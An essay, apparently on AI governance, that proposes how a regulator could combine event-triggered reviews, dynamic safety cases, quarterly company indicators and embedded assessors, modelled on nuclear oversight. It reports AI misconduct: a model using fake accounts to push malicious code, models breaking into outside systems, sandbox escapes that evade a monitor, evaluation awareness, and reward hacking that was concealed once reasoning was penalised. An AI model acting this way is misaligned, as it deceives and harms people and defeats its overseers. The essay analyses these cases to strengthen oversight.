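An event-triggered review starts when something goes wrong or a model crosses a threshold. AISI reviewed its own testing this way after Anthropic's Mythos 5, during an AISI test, used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). AISI paused its most dangerous cybersecurity tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests. It reported the incident in August and could resume most of its testing by 1 October (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous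 capabilities*, 2026), which is faster than an annual review timetable would have allowed.

But an event can trigger a review only once somebody notices it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. It found a fourth in August, while collecting records to share with METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates that incident to January, so a review triggered by it would have started about seven months late.

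A developer can also keep the safety case continuously up to date. Cârlan and colleagues proposed a system for this, based on methods used for self-driving cars, in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). The developer writes the argument in a form that software can check and attaches a measurable indicator to each claim that could stop being true. If an indicator passes its limit, the software flags the claim and everything that depends on it, and people revise that part of the case.

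Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a model cannot help a novice attack a company's network, based on evidence that novices using it succeed no more often than novices using a search engine. The indicator might be the difference between the two success rates. If a new software tool makes the model more useful and the difference grows, the system reopens this claim but not the argument about biological weapons. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a template for cyberattack risks. They accept that the initial argument still has to be correct, and the software can only check assumptions somebody wrote down.

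*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* similarly links monitoring to the argument. Companies have adopted simpler versions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misaligned models as eight numbered claims, which makes it easier to see which one a new finding affects. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it described the change in alignment risk "as a Delta", meaning a difference from the previous assessment.

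Updating a safety case by assessing only what has changed since the last version is quick, and probably the only practical method for a company that releases a model every few weeks. But small changes can add up to a large one, which is the problem periodic reviews exist to solve. A developer that updates its safety case this way therefore still needs to review the whole case occasionally.

### What an indicator needs

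Quarterly indicators would be much cheaper than repeated reviews. But American reactor indicators depend on four conditions, none of which AI developers meet well: many similar reactors, measures that keep the same meaning, thresholds that correspond to risk, and figures that are hard to manipulate.

The NRC had around a hundred reactors to compare, which let it set most of its thresholds so that about 95% of plants were rated green. METR counted only twelve companies with frontier safety policies in 2025, so the remaining 5% would be less than one company.

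A regulator could instead count something that each developer has in large numbers, such as records of what its models did, but the resulting rate can depend heavily on which records are included. When Anthropic searched for break-ins, it first scanned about 141,000 records and found three incidents, or about 21 per million. After it had found a fourth, it scanned about 481 million records, including many from other kinds of work, and found no others as serious. The rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500, to about 0.008 per million, because Anthropic changed what it counted. Records from copies of one model are also not independent tests. All four incidents had a common cause, since the same outside partner had built all the tests and had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet.

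Measures also become less informative as models improve. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were too easy for its Opus 4.6 model. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether the model could automate research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). One answer in a survey of that size changes the result by about six percentage points, and METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based its conclusion on other evidence. Outside testers have similar trouble. When METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR chose to process the runs.

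How an indicator is defined can affect the result as much as which model is tested. AISI tested whether models could escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards succeeded in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of the test runs, and counting those refusals as failures would have lowered the figure to 16%. The 45% is relevant if someone has removed the model's reluctance to escape, while the 16% is closer to what an unmodified test run would produce. A company that could choose between the two figures would probably publish the lower one.

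Setting thresholds is harder still, because nobody can convert an AI indicator into a probability of harm. A white finding at an American reactor, by contrast, corresponds to an added chance of core damage of at least one in a million per year. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either, and no evidence shows that danger begins at 2. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. The new threshold may be better, but a company near its own limit has a reason to move it, so a regulator should have to approve the change.

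### When the model affects the measurement

An AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, which a reactor cannot do, although a nuclear company can still manipulate its figures. UK AISI found that in 96% of the runs in one pre-release alignment test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents weaker monitoring as a trend across the industry, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

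A model that considers this possibility may still behave as it would in real use, so the 96% is not a rate of deception. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a more direct measure. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a significant choice in 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not say whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. It also disagrees with AISI about whether its newer models behave better because of training or because they recognise the tests.

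Tests can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves on one task in 20 when it believes the task is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test on 96% of test tasks, it will misbehave on 0.2% of them. If it suspects a test on only 10% of real tasks, it will misbehave on 4.5% of them, more than 20 times the rate in testing.

Companies can also spoil an indicator by training a model to improve it. Google examined a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty had applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The concern was reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the results:

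- Words associated with shortcuts, Google's measure of how openly the model discussed them, became 61% less frequent.
- Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. A regulator monitoring only the model's words would have seen a 61% improvement. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model discussed shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. A regulator that set a target for this indicator would encourage companies to apply such a penalty deliberately.

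### What indicators can do

These failures mostly concern indicators of how a model behaves. Indicators of how the company behaves are more promising, because the model has less influence over them. A regulator could ask every developer each quarter for:

- the number of serious incidents, how long each went unnoticed, and how many records staff searched;
- the time between an alert and the moment when staff stopped the model;
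- the share of internal AI agents' work that a monitor checks;
- the share of deliberately planted attacks that the monitor catches;
- the number of known security flaws still open after 30 days.

A company already needs most of these figures to run its security, so reporting them takes little extra work. They are frequent enough to show a decline between reviews, and outsiders could compare companies if the regulator set standard definitions. For example, a regulator could ask how quickly each developer can stop a misbehaving model and learn which ones lack anything like OpenAI's 35-second shutdown system.

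Such figures are useful even without a risk-based threshold. AISI cannot say what rate of undetected escapes would be safe, but it used the same test on successive models and found a large increase. A regulator could reasonably ask the developer to explain such a rise.

Bad results are more informative than good ones. If a monitor misses a third of the planted attacks, the company has a problem, but if it catches them all, the attacks may have been too easy. Davis-Besse's indicators were green while acid ate through the lid of its reactor, and an AI developer's indicators could also look good while a problem develops. A regulator should therefore use bad results to start an inspection, but should not let a company skip one because its results are good. It also has to avoid punishing companies for finding and reporting incidents. Anthropic's count of break-ins rose from three to four because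 it looked harder, so a company that reports none after a small search should worry a regulator more than one that reports some after a thorough search.

### Assessors inside the companies

AI developers have begun to admit outsiders who work on site, as the NRC's resident inspectors do. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "employee-like access" to an outside team, which he compared to bank supervisors. Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It gave the six METR staff company equipment, office space and access that 春夏冬 (*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026) describes as close to that of its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require certain redactions, according to EconoTimes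 (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and describes work by four organisations. Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reasonably compares Goodfire's work to contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

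| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | NRC resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks | Permanent |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and a large number of past records | The whole plant, by law |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and must confirm what its staff said unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | The NRC decides, and withholds security results |
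| Consequence of a bad finding | The company decides | The company decides | The company decides | The action matrix sets a minimum response |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule could discourage employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

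The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious, because the July break-in at Hugging Face mainly involved such a model. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the managers, but the public will not see them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. Security researchers usually allow this delay, and it does little harm if it has a limit.

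Outside reviewers who see more of a developer's work can judge it better, but they may be able to explain less of their judgement. METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gave METR's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect information that could help other developers. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic held a veto over its publication but removed nothing. That review drew only on Anthropic's internal report, so it probably contained fewer secrets. A government inspector would face the same problem, although the inspector's agency could act on evidence that the public never saw.

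All these arrangements also depend on the companies' consent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No" because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and METR's right to publish without a veto partly answers the argument, since Anthropic would look bad if it ended the arrangement after a critical report. But the risk of looking bad is a weaker safeguard than a law. METR's six people outnumber the resident inspectors at most plants and know the technology well, but they cannot order anyone to do anything.

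### A combined scheme

An AI regulator could combine these methods. Each developer would maintain one safety case for the whole company, divided into claims, and update the affected claims whenever it changed a model. It would report the company indicators every quarter, and inspectors with a legal right of access would work inside the company and check how it produced the figures. Once a year, the developer would fully review its models, safeguards, security and management, including the combined effect of the year's changes.

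Annual reviews are a compromise. If a full review takes about four months, a company has eight months to act on the findings before the next review starts. With reviews every six months, it would have only two.

Certain events would start a full review early:

- A model attacks a real outside system without permission, or escapes from containment that the safety case treats as secure.
- A model reaches a capability threshold, or comes so close that the error in the measurement could hide a crossing.
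- A test that the case relies on stops working, because models get nearly full marks or usually recognise it.
- The combined effect of several updates exceeds a limit in the case.
- Inspectors report that they cannot reach a conclusion because the company has refused them access.

The regulator would decide whether one of these events had happened, because the company would have a reason to deny it. A smaller problem, such as a poor result on one indicator, would lead only to an inspection of the cause.

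Suppose a developer's staff give its AI agents 2 million tasks a year. At the January review, the company estimates that an agent attempts something forbidden in one task in 100,000 and that monitors miss 5% of these attempts. That makes 20 attempts a year, one of them undetected. The safety case sets a limit of five undetected attempts.

In April the company triples its use of agents. The team responsible calculates that there will be 60 attempts, three of them undetected, and accepts the change. In May another team introduces a model that writes down less of its reasoning, so monitors miss 15% of attempts. That team still uses January's figure of 20 attempts, so it also calculates three undetected attempts and accepts the change. In July an inspector compares the quarterly figures, multiplies 60 attempts by 15% and gets nine undetected attempts. This exceeds the limit and starts a full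 review, although nobody has reported an incident and no model has crossed a capability threshold.

The inspector should not put much trust in the estimate of nine undetected attempts. The rate of one in 100,000 comes partly from tests that the model may have recognised as tests, and if the true rate is ten times higher, the company should expect 90. The review would therefore have to examine records of real work inside the company as well as repeat the tests.

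One objection is that the reviews would never stop. In 2026, OpenAI would have set off at least one of these triggers and Anthropic several. Specialists are scarce, so the regulator could cover several triggers in one review, examining only the affected claims in depth and then checking how they combine with the rest. Near-constant review may also have been appropriate in a year like 2026. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk.

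False alarms should also do less harm than at a power station. While the review continues, the developer in the example could return to its previous model, whose monitors miss only 5% of attempts, and expect three undetected attempts instead of nine. This would make its staff somewhat less productive but would not interrupt anyone's electricity supply. A company that has published a model's files for anyone to download cannot withdraw the model in this way, because it cannot recall the copies. For such a model, the full review would have to come before release.
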